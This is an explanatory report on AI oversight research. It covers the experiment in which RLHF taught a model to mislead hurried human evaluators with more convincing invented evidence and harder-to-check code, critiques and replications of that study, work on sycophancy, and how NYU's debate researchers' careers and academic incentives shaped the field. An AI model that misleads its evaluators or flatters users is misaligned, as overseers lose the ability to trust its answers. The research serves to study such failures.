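Agreement between simulated raters and people about which method is best helps researchers choose a method. It is less useful for oversight, because a simulated rater that prefers the same answers as people may share their misconceptions. Researchers still need human participants to find out whether training makes a model better at fooling people.

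### Does RLHF make mistakes harder to see?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran that experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The nine authors, including Perez, Khan, Bowman and He He, worked at Tsinghua University, Berkeley, Anthropic, NYU and George Washington University. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the paper among its fellows' work.

The researchers measured separately whether an answer was correct and whether a person with limited time approved of it. They trained the model on an automatic score that imitates human approval, rather than on either of these measurements.

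For the story task, the researchers used Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model. They first trained it to imitate arguments from NYU's 2023 debates, then to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models. One was trained on 8,525 human verdicts collected for Khan's debate experiments, and the other on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

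For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so they rewarded a model for passing the two easiest official tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged answers about the stories. They could see the story but had only three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced each one. Nobody saw the same question twice.

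| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdict wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, debate verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a change in the mix of questions. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

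The increase was widespread, with error rates rising for more than 70% of the freelancers in both story settings and for nine of the ten students. With only ten students, the result for programming is barely significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF. The freelancers used all three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

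Wen and colleagues also compared the model's outputs before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all the tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-RLHF version had passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

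When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness improved and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage programs, but this one did little better than chance. They concluded that researchers should not assume a detector that works on deliberately corrupted models will catch misleading behaviour that arises by accident.

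An obvious objection is that the three-minute limit is far too short for reading a whole QuALITY text. Wen and colleagues answer that raters in practice are often in a hurry too. They did not vary the limit or the evaluators' skill, so the experiment can't show how much evaluators would benefit from extra time or greater skill.

### The missing stories

The more damaging objection to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* concerns the training. The paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with studies that deliberately induce deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reran the code because they wanted to build on the work. Their version of the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

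They traced this to the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that more than 86% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no story at all. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

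Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%.

When the researchers went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little. With the original code, its accuracy had fallen as its reward rose, but that did not happen this time. The fall in accuracy therefore depended on the older model or its instructions.

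Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long text, and that shortening inputs is common outside the richest labs. Their paper mentions neither choice. The first point has some merit, because judges in the debate experiments could not read the story either. But those judges saw quotations that software had checked and, in debates, an opponent's arguments, while the reward models were given neither.

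Shortening the story for the model itself is harder to defend because it reversed the expertise gap. The human evaluators had the full story, so they knew more than the model they were checking.

The results from the human study are still valid for the models that people evaluated. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that study and retrained a model in only one of the three settings. In the programming setting, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. This is a less severe flaw, and nobody has shown how much it affected the result. Still, the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size. It shows that a model can learn to mislead people when neither it nor its reward model has the information needed to be right.

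### Evidence from later models

Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, evaluators gave their highest rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, far more than before. The responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true statements that give a false impression. On questions about politics, these rose by four to ten percentage points.

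Much of the recent work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to the preference data and works out when a bias in that data passes into the reward model and then into the trained model's behaviour. On this account, sycophancy depends on which responses the raters preferred, so developers can look for the bias before training.

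Further training can also reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model that share pretraining but differ in later training. The newer version was sycophantic about a tenth as often. It would therefore be a mistake to apply an error rate from a 2024 experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model to the systems people use now.

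In the same comparison, the parts of the network involved in both sycophancy and lying had hardly changed, which is a reason for caution. The researchers also trained two smaller models specifically against sycophancy. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, but the internal signals they measured again changed little. They found a similar overlap between sycophancy and lying in a small model that had received no feedback training, so RLHF seems to strengthen a tendency that already exists after pretraining.

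## Where the NYU researchers went

Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, who had both come from NYU, were working at Anthropic when they helped write the 2024 paper on whether RLHF makes mistakes harder to spot. Their careers aren't enough to show that university research on oversight leads to jobs in lab safety teams, because anyone writing about a field mostly comes across people who stayed in it. A fairer test would start with a list of people chosen without regard to what they did next.

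The list of NYU researchers used here comes mainly from five papers: the two debate studies from 2022, the debate study from 2023, QuALITY, and GPQA. Dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists their authors, 20 of whom were at NYU. (Harsh Trivedi, who shared first authorship of both 2022 studies, was at Stony Brook University.) The list also includes two members of the NYU Alignment Research Group (ARG) who wrote none of these papers, for a total of 22. They are Mengye Ren, one of the three leaders NYU named in July 2026, and Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student. The list may still omit several of the dozen or so researchers who started the ARG.

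### Ten careers out of 22

| Person | Role at NYU | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | Professor | Anthropic, on leave from NYU |
| He He | Professor | Still at NYU |
| Mengye Ren | Professor | Still at NYU |
| Julian Michael | Research scientist | Scale AI, then Meta |
| David Rein | Researcher | METR |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Postdoc | UK AI Security Institute |
| Ethan Perez | Doctoral student | Anthropic |
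| Jacob Pfau | Doctoral student | UK AI Security Institute, then probably Resolution |
| Richard Yuanzhe Pang | Doctoral student | Meta |
| Johnny Ma | Master's student | HBO Max |

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Sorted by latest post, the ten look like this:

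| Role at NYU | Lab safety team | Other lab work | Government or non-profit | University | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Postdocs and research staff | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faculty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The other twelve are Alicia Parrish, Angelica Chen, Nikita Nangia, Jason Phang, Vishakh Padmakumar, Amanpreet Singh Saimbhi, Salsabila Mahdi, Jackson Petty, Julien Dirani, Nitish Joshi, Jana Thompson and Betty Li Hou. Their current positions have not been checked, so their absence from the tables does not mean they left the field or would be hard to trace.

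Six of the ten now work on AI safety or evaluation outside a university. Among all 22 people on the list, the share could be anywhere from 27% to 82%, depending on how many of the other twelve do such work. The share among the ten is probably higher than in the full list, because safety researchers are easier to find. Training programmes and career advisers publish profiles of them, while someone who became a data scientist at a streaming service, for example, has little reason to mention an old reading test.

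### Bowman's leave

When Bowman announced the ARG in 2022, he called his visiting position at Anthropic a sabbatical. On an older university page, he dated his leave "2022 through at least 2025". He was spending most of his time leading an alignment and evaluation group at Anthropic. In a more recent biography, Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he introduces his university affiliations with "When I was active at NYU".

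Bowman already had tenure, so he could try a job in industry without giving up his university post. A doctoral student or a postdoc on a one-year contract doesn't have that option. He could also keep advising research at NYU, but he stopped accepting new students. When he founded the ARG, he had expected it to take on another couple of doctoral students in the next round of applications. He He and Ren could still supervise students.

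### Perez's interest in debate

Perez's doctoral supervisors were Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, not Bowman. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy funded his doctorate, according to his speaker biography on Underline.

*Ethan Perez*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, traces Perez's interest in safety to his time as an undergraduate, when he came across the organisation's website, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and signed up for one-to-one advice. The proposal for AI debate particularly inspired him, and he took an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. While there, he considered postponing a doctorate to start a robotics company with a friend from the lab. After a last-minute call with an adviser, he decided he should probably get more research experience and a doctorate first.

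80,000 Hours has an interest in stories where its advice changes someone's life, so it may overstate how much the call mattered. It is more certain that Perez published his first debate experiment in 2019, three years before Bowman founded the ARG. While still at NYU, Perez wrote a statement, *Ethan Perez*, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. In it, he said he wanted to train AI to tell people true things they did not already know.

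Ethan Perez joined Anthropic in 2022 and continued to spend some time with Bowman's group. According to his MATS page, he now leads a team working on AI control, which limits the harm a model can do if it works against its developers, and on adversarial robustness, which makes models harder to trick or misuse.

### Rein and Michael

David Rein was an early employee of Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models, before he joined Bowman at NYU to work on alignment. The 2023 debate paper lists him under both NYU and Cohere.

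At METR, Rein studies how long a task AI systems can complete. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he explains this work using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a "50% time horizon" of four hours and 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. This work has more in common with GPQA than with debate, since it and GPQA both require hard tasks and careful measurement of how people do on them. His dblp entry also lists a 2025 paper that measures how AI affects the productivity of experienced programmers. One of his co-authors was Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates at OpenAI.

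Julian Michael came to oversight from formal semantics, which describes the meaning of sentences in precise, logic-like terms. His research scientist profile, NYU Center for Data Science's *Julian Michael*, lists both subjects and says he is especially interested in debate as a way to train and evaluate models. By April 2025, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025), he headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests. His home page now says he works on AI safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta.

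The table lists him under lab safety because of that description. Pang is also at Meta, as a research scientist, but the table lists him under other lab work because his job title doesn't indicate safety work. The boundary between the two columns is not very sharp. Someone who writes difficult tests for a model can do much the same work on either kind of team, and developers can use the results to make the model safer or just more capable.

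### Pfau and the inventors of debate

Pfau went from a university oversight group to an oversight job in government. He started his doctorate in autumn 2022, supervised by Bowman and He He. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* describes his work that year as demonstrating that language models can fail to generalise honestly, meaning that a model trained to be honest on some questions may not be honest on others.

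According to his CV, Pfau began contract work for Anthropic in December 2023. He helped write a report on how a developer should respond to the possibility that its models deserve moral consideration. By April 2025 he was on AISI's alignment team. In a talk that month, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), he explained how the team used safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. The team breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that different researchers can prove or test in parallel. Debate was one of the methods it examined this way, and in May 2025 he co-wrote a sketch of a safety case based on debate. MATS's *Jacob Pfau* describes him as both a scientist at AISI and a doctoral student at NYU, so he took the job before finishing his degree.

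In June 2026 Pfau was one of seven people who announced a new non-profit for alignment research. The first author of the announcement, *Sequent*, was Geoffrey Irving, one of the three inventors of debate. *Sequent* argued that, before anyone trained a superintelligent system, experimental work at AI labs was unlikely to show that the system would be safe. It proposed combining theory with experiments and automating much of the research. Pfau probably joined the organisation, but the only evidence is his authorship of the announcement, and his profile on the forum where it appeared still listed his affiliation as AISI.

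The non-profit is now called Resolution. Its first funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs, while the other $108 million does not. Pfau could therefore leave the university for well-funded oversight research without joining a company that builds frontier models.

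Debate itself is now a smaller part of most of the others' work. The MATS page *Asa Cooper Stickland* describes attacks that test AI control measures for weaknesses, and "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them. Experience with debate may have been useful mainly as practice in designing experiments on models that people cannot trust.

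### How people moved

Bowman's leave from NYU seems so far to have done more to keep the university's research connected to Anthropic than to move its researchers there. He led a group at Anthropic while advising researchers at NYU, so he knew which of them were good and could recommend them. But besides Bowman, only Perez among the ten has a permanent job at Anthropic, and Perez joined in the same year as Bowman and had other supervisors. Rein, Michael, Cooper Stickland and Pfau all worked with Bowman at NYU during his leave and then took jobs elsewhere, although Pfau did contract work for Anthropic first. Yanda Chen, a doctoral student whom He He co-advised, joined Anthropic after finishing in 2024, but wrote none of the five papers. The twelve unchecked careers could change this conclusion.

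Joint papers are also weak evidence of a hiring channel. Many papers from 2023 and 2024 list both NYU and Anthropic, partly because Bowman and Perez had already moved to Anthropic and kept working with former colleagues. Working on such a paper can still help a student by showing a lab's researchers what the student can do.

In the ARG's announcement, Bowman recommended that readers who wanted a job in the field consider Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, the non-profit Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. He admitted that some of these labs were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work, but thought that if they were hiring people to work on safety, it was worth making sure those people succeeded.

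Internships brought people in at an earlier stage. When Perez advertised for interns during the last year of his doctorate, he expected each to spend four to eight months on a project and publish the result as first author at a leading conference. Papers like that get young researchers considered for lab jobs or doctorates. He suggested three topics: pretraining models on better text, learning from richer forms of human feedback, and finding tasks on which larger models do worse. The first two closely match later papers by Korbak and colleagues and by Scheurer and colleagues, which he co-wrote. Several ARG members helped run a prize competition on the third.

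Mentoring programmes connect many of the same people. Cooper Stickland went through MATS under Owain Evans and has since mentored for MATS and two similar fellowships. Michael mentored a scalable oversight project that began at MATS, and Perez also mentors there. In 2023, during his first year at NYU, Pfau mentored four people at AI Safety Camp who were moving into AI safety. These programmes accept applicants with no connection to NYU, so people could get the experience and contacts for a job in a safety team without going there.

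### Training or selection?

People may have gone into safety work because of what they learned at NYU, or chosen NYU because they already wanted to do safety work. Suppose 60% of a group's members end up in safety jobs, compared with 20% of similar students elsewhere. If half of the group's members would have taken such jobs anyway, the group is responsible for only ten of the forty percentage points between them.

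Several of the researchers were clearly interested in alignment before they came to NYU. Perez was reading about debate before he started his doctorate. Pfau had already co-written a paper on reinforcement learning agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Rein came to NYU from a company to work on alignment. The group also selected for this interest. The NYU Alignment Research Group's 2023 advertisement for a postdoc required familiarity with alignment research. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Bowman said he was open to co-advising students who were interested in the risks of AI but wanted to use different methods from his.

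The work people did at NYU supports the same conclusion. Bowman, Perez, Michael and Rein each helped write at least one of the three debate papers, and all four now work on safety or evaluation. Ma and Pang, who also worked on GPQA, helped build QuALITY, a reading test, and neither is known to have a safety job. If contact with the group were enough to change people's plans, some of those who came to write reading questions should have ended up in safety too. Two people are too few to settle this, but there are similar cases, such as Angelica Chen, who worked on QuALITY and the single-turn debates. The NYU Center for Data Science lists her interests as language understanding and how well models generalise. Careers like hers would be better evidence of the group's effect than another example of someone who moved into safety, and hers is among the twelve still to check.

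Even if the university never changed anyone's mind about working on safety, its training would still matter to a lab that cannot find enough qualified people. Perez already wanted to work on safety when he was thinking about a robotics company, which explains why he later applied for safety jobs, but he was not yet an experienced researcher. His doctorate gave him several years of practice, published papers and time at DeepMind and Facebook, and this training may explain why Anthropic hired him. Michael is a more plausible case of a change in direction, because he already had a research career in semantics. But he had led the 2022 survey of language researchers before he worked on the 2023 debates, so his interest did not start with the debates.

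Of the doctoral students He He advised who finished in 2024, Pang went to Meta, Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind and Yanda Chen to Anthropic. Three of her former postdocs became professors instead. One of them, Shi Feng, whom Bowman co-advised, is now at George Washington University and co-wrote the 2024 RLHF paper with eight others. NYU's list of former members of another of its machine learning groups includes three doctoral students who finished in 2026, of whom two went to the AI companies ByteDance and Reflection AI and one to a research fellowship. Students from groups with no particular focus on oversight also go to AI companies, so a comparison between groups has to explain the kind of work their students do there rather than the move itself.

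That other group would be a poor comparison by itself, because its students may have arrived with quite different interests. A better comparison would match people by field, year and career stage, and use their applications to judge how much they already cared about safety. Applicants the ARG narrowly rejected would be especially useful. If they got safety jobs as often as the people it accepted, the ARG probably made little difference to where people ended up. If they got them less often, part of the gap might still be because the ARG picked stronger researchers. Whoever classifies the jobs should look at what people do in them, without knowing which group they came from.

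The comparison would also need far more people than NYU could supply. A study would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 25% at the usual significance level. The NYU list has 22 people, three of whom were already professors, so researchers would have to pool records from several universities.

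## How academic incentives shaped the work

In 2022 Samuel Bowman co-wrote two debate papers at NYU and a sandwiching paper at Anthropic, and all three used QuALITY. Because he worked on the same problem for two employers in the same year, comparing the papers is a rough test of whether academic incentives changed the style of oversight research. University researchers need publications, and NYU's experiments look much more like ordinary language research than OpenAI's physics debates do, so an effect is plausible. But several features that look academic also appear in the labs' work.

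### Two employers, one question set

| | Single-turn debate, NYU | Two-turn debate, NYU | Questions with a model, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering | 194 | 16 | 10 (8 counted) |
| Recruited through | Mechanical Turk | Upwork | Surge AI |
| Significance test on the main comparison, in the body of the paper | No | Yes | No |
| Authors | 7 | 7 | 47 |
| Bowman's place in the list | Last | Last | First |
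| Venue | Workshop on language | Workshop on safety | Preprint |

The university collected the largest sample and may well have spent more on participants than Anthropic did. The arguments that Parrish and colleagues released for the single-turn study cover 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each question in each of three conditions. If all the released questions went through every condition, the workers made more than 13,000 judgements, at a cost of about $5,700. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues collected 2,000 answers. The QuALITY half can have taken at most 83 hours, which would cost less than $1,700 at Surge AI's minimum rate of $20 an hour.

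Anthropic had a model, and 38 of the 47 authors contributed only to models or infrastructure that the company had not otherwise published. Bowman led the project and did most of the experimental work. On the single-turn paper from NYU, he was the last author, which is usually the supervisor's place, and Parrish, Trivedi and Perez shared first authorship.

The two-turn study includes a formal analysis of variance, which tests whether several factors affect a score. The body of the single-turn paper only compares accuracy across conditions, as the Anthropic paper does, so the use of statistical tests does not differ consistently between the two employers.

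The papers differ more clearly in framing. Parrish and colleagues introduced debate as a way for question-answering systems to explain themselves, and discussed earlier work on explanations in fields such as medical diagnosis. The Anthropic paper starts from the need to supervise powerful AI, including models that might be "acting intentionally to mislead us". Bowman did adapt his writing to his readers. In *All of Sam Bowman's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments, he explained that an earlier draft of his underclaiming paper had discussed researchers' less flattering motives. He switched to the most charitable account so that he would not lose the people he was criticising.

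Tact towards language researchers can't fully explain how the work was framed. The two-turn debate paper was still framed around question answering even though it went to a workshop on AI safety, and in 2023 NYU's debate researchers wrote openly about scalable oversight.

Bowman also brought academic habits to the lab. His Anthropic team used only the validation questions, the part of each dataset meant for experimenting, because language researchers disapprove of colleagues who read the test questions. Participants answered all their assisted questions before the unassisted ones, so any benefit from practice would make the model look less helpful.

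OpenAI's debate team worked in a third style. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues posted write-ups on a forum, explaining which rules they had tried, how dishonest debaters had got round them and what still worried them. They changed the rules whenever somebody found a loophole, which would ruin a controlled comparison but was the purpose of their project. OpenAI still publishes in this style on its alignment research blog, which offers "informal updates" from the team.

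### A paper for every project?

NYU's debate project produced a paper at each early step, including the ones that failed. The single-turn study appeared in May 2022 at an ACL workshop in Dublin on learning from natural language. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, came next, at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Bowman described it as a quick follow-up to find out whether more extensive debate experiments on this task would work. A lab could have settled that with an internal memo, but the NYU group published a paper, which gave the researchers something to put on a CV and gave outsiders a result they could cite.

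Bowman said the group would next explore other settings in a "fail-fast style". The group published one later failure, the 2024 pilots with judges who could not program, as a forum post rather than as a paper.

The 2023 debate study was much slower. Julian Michael and colleagues needed "nearly a full year" to get from the first pilots to the final results, because the design, engineering and logistics were complex. Michael later estimated that each human debate took about two person-hours. At that rate the 154 debates took roughly 300 hours, or two months of full-time work for one person, so debating can account for only a small part of the year. The team also had to write the software, settle the rules, train and motivate the judges, and find times when everyone could take part.

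Some of that labour was unavoidable. Debaters had to spend about half an hour reading a story so that they knew more about it than the judge. A judge who had heard one debate about a story knew too much to judge another about the same story, so each judge needed a new story every time. Different academic incentives would not have removed this work, although a lab could have hired more people to share it.

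### Answer keys and baselines

Reviewers can easily assess an experiment with an answer key and a comparison group, and all three NYU studies had both. But a paper's acceptance doesn't show that its reviewers required either feature. Answer keys also don't seem to be a specifically academic preference, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which came from OpenAI, had already called for questions with known answers, and Anthropic's experiment relied on them too.

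Researchers prefer sandwiching mainly because of the problem they study. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that researchers ideally want to know whether they are doing better on tasks where nobody knows what "better" means. They can't measure that, so they use sandwiching, which relies on tasks where somebody does know.

Baselines are slightly better evidence of academic pressure, because OpenAI's team gave theirs up and NYU's team added one late. Michael and colleagues had been collecting debates for about four months when they developed their baseline, consultancy. Without it, they could have reported how often judges were right, but not whether having a second debater made a difference. A reviewer would surely have complained about this, but so would any other careful reader, and the researchers may simply have wanted to know themselves.

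Bowman thought about what established researchers would respect. He warned that an AI safety contest with large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to them. He admitted that a contest he was helping to run raised some of the same concerns, but thought its partly quantifiable scoring, larger panel and outside reviewers would reduce them.

### Data that people can use again

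In language research, a good dataset earns credit regardless of the first experiment's results. Parrish and colleagues presented the single-turn study partly as a way to build a dataset, which they hoped would eventually help train models to argue for different answers and cite evidence. The arguments didn't help judges, but the researchers still had a dataset to release and to build on in the two-turn study.

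The same habit shaped GPQA. NYU's online archive lists the proceedings of COLM, a conference on language models, as GPQA's publisher. The full record classifies GPQA as a dataset and places it in the collection of the university's Machine Learning for Language Lab.

Bowman and colleagues listed a research paradigm, an experiment and a conclusion as the contributions of their Anthropic paper, but no dataset. Outsiders did eventually get the conversations from their experiment, which Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. When someone asked about material from another debate project, apparently not one of NYU's, Bowman said that sharing it was possible but cumbersome and would probably wait for a full paper. He added that his NYU group had released data from a similar set-up.

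The academic incentive to produce reusable datasets helped oversight research. Other teams trained models on the transcripts from 2023, which would have taken them months to collect. But reusable datasets favour short, self-contained questions with fixed answers, and these can stop being useful as tests. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum write-up of experiments with code, logic and mathematics, reports dropping several question sets because too many of the official answers were wrong. On others, the models already scored as high as the faulty answers allowed.

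### Students, money and models

The academic calendar affected the 2023 data. Most participants were undergraduates, and the team hired different people in spring and summer as their availability changed. This reliance on students partly explains why the mix of judges and debaters was uneven across formats. There is no similar evidence that anyone chose a research question because a thesis was due, though it probably happened at times.

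Small budgets shaped the work less than one might expect. In an undated comment, Bowman said that factors other than talent and outside support limited his lab. The 2023 team had money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation. GPQA had the same funders, plus the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and free use of NYU's computing centre.

Access to models was a bigger constraint. The two NYU studies of 2022 used no model, while Anthropic could have participants use its own chatbot. For the 2023 study, OpenAI supplied credits and access to a version of GPT-4 that could read a whole story. The NYU researchers could give GPT-4 instructions but could not retrain it to debate. The programming pilots had the same problem in 2024, when commercial models would not lie well enough. The researchers thought they could retrain a large open model themselves,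 but that it would take a fair amount of work.

Arnesen and two colleagues, all at NYU, did train debaters that year, but they used a much smaller model. Researchers there could therefore study whether training improves debate in principle, but not what happens when someone trains one of the strongest models to win.

### Was the 2023 paper bound to sound positive?

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, posted a link to the study on the Alignment Forum in November 2023. After reading the abstract, one reader wrote that an academic group was bound to call debate promising whatever it had found, because that is how academic publishing works, and that people were supposed to read between the lines and notice a negative result. After looking at the data, the reader added that only one comparison among the four formats was significant, with p = 0.04, and wondered whether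 the team had corrected for multiple comparisons. The reader was still glad that somebody had run the experiment.

Michael replied that he considered the result positive and would have made it clear in the paper if he had thought otherwise. He wrote that human debate versus human consultancy was the one comparison the team had cared about from the beginning, so they had not corrected for the other comparisons. He also wished they had more data.

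The disagreement about p-values turns on how many comparisons count. Four formats make six pairs. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives

$$6 \times 0.04 = 0.24$$

and that is nowhere near significant. If the human comparison was the only one that mattered, 0.04 stands. Michael's account is plausible, because the study asks whether a second expert helps and this is the obvious way to find out. But the team cannot have fixed the details before it began collecting debates in February, as it developed the consultancy format only in June. It could have settled on the comparison before seeing any consultancy results, which would be nearly as good, but readers have to take Michael's word for that.

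The abstract gives the critic a better argument. It reports that people judged human debates more accurately than human consultancies, and that debate seems to improve as debaters become more skilled. It doesn't mention that judges were no more accurate with GPT-4's debates than with its consultancies, so someone who read only the abstract would take the GPT-4 experiment as further support for debate.

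Michael and colleagues are more candid in the rest of the paper. They state the GPT-4 result plainly in the introduction, though they immediately suggest that the model may not yet argue or deceive well enough. They also report that the average judge in three of the four formats would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start, which suggests they were not trying to hide bad news. The abstract is more optimistic than the evidence, but readers can see why in the results.

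The claim that the group would have spun any result also fails because, as another forum reader noted, people from the same group had already published two papers and stated in the titles that debate does not help. A defender of the criticism could answer that only Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar worked on both the 2023 paper and one of the earlier papers, and that the null results appeared at workshops, which carry less prestige than main conferences. Academic incentives might still reward positive results more, but they did not prevent this group from publishing negative ones.

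The two-turn paper overstated a negative result. From an experiment with 16 judges, Parrish and colleagues concluded that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format". A year later, the group got a positive result with the same question set. These papers suggest that researchers feel pressure to reach a definite conclusion that fits in a title, which can lead them to overstate negative results as easily as positive ones.

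The programming postmortem was not peer reviewed, yet its author still denied that the failure counted against debate. The argument was reasonable, but an enthusiast would explain any failure the same way. Michael described his starting point as "debate optimism". Belief in a method can therefore produce a favourable reading even without academic publishing incentives. The forum write-up on code, logic and mathematics likewise described its results as the first open ones to give strong evidence for a form of debate training.

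University researchers have continued to publish results both for and against debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change did 4% to 10% better with debate than with consultancy. Guan and Hou, at Harvard, trained models to debate and report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Their models learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

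### Weak models, old habits and particular people

People did the arguing in the early experiments because language models could not yet do it well enough. According to Quanta Magazine, models were too weak to test debate when OpenAI's researchers proposed it in 2018, so the researchers worked on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. NYU's researchers faced a milder version of the same problem in 2022. By 2023 academic incentives had not changed, but the models had improved, and Bowman was describing debates between AI systems, with human judges, as his group's main agenda.

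Weak models cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic ran an experiment with a chatbot in 2022. They also do not explain why NYU paid strangers to judge debates while OpenAI's researchers mostly judged one another's. That difference seems to come from the tradition of crowdsourcing in language research. Parrish and colleagues gave their online workers a qualification test, small bonuses for right answers and occasional trick questions to check their attention, all familiar practices in the field. Bowman had collected sentence pairs from online workers as a student, long before he ran a debate experiment. These habits may have begun as responses to academic incentives, but by 2022 the researchers would probably have worked this way in any job.

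The Anthropic paper supports this interpretation. After moving to a lab, Bowman still hired outsiders through an agency, used two established question sets and compared the results with several baselines. The differences mostly reflected what the lab could supply or did not need. He had a capable model and many co-authors who had built it, and the study used only a handful of participants and had no dataset to promote.

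Some of the contrast with OpenAI may also come down to individuals. Barnes and Christiano might have written exploratory forum posts even if they had been professors. Comparing Bowman's papers is better because it holds the person constant, but he was the senior author at NYU and did most of the experimental work at Anthropic, so his role changed along with his employer. Separating these explanations would require several researchers who ran similar projects at both a university and an AI lab. On this evidence, academic incentives best explain the separate papers for small steps and the emphasis on releasing data. They are a poor explanation for the use of human debaters and explain almost nothing about the use of answer keys.

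### What the academic style gained and lost

The forum critic quickly found the p-value, sample sizes and error bars in the 2023 paper. Nobody could have attacked OpenAI's physics debates in the same way, because the team had no comparison to report. With a formal experiment, sceptics can dispute specific results, and the next team can reanalyse the data if argument doesn't settle the dispute. Likewise, later researchers could learn from the two null results exactly which version of debate had failed, so Michael and colleagues could change the rules and the expertise gap.

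Academic incentives led to a less thorough search for ways to break debate. At OpenAI, a few researchers spent months attacking their own rules on questions chosen to be tricky, which is how they found arguments whose errors neither side could locate. An experiment that compares formats needs stable rules and many similar questions, and a strange failure in one debate is recorded only as one wrong verdict. The NYU team partly made up for this by reading every failed human session and discussing mistakes in feedback meetings, but it could not rule out dishonest strategies that its debaters never discovered.

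The choice of questions also left out some kinds of expertise. In NYU's 2023 debates, a few quotations could usually settle a question. But an expert's intuition may rest on thousands of past cases, none of which proves much by itself, so a debater with such knowledge might be right and still have nothing short and convincing to show the judge. Michael and colleagues listed this as an open problem.
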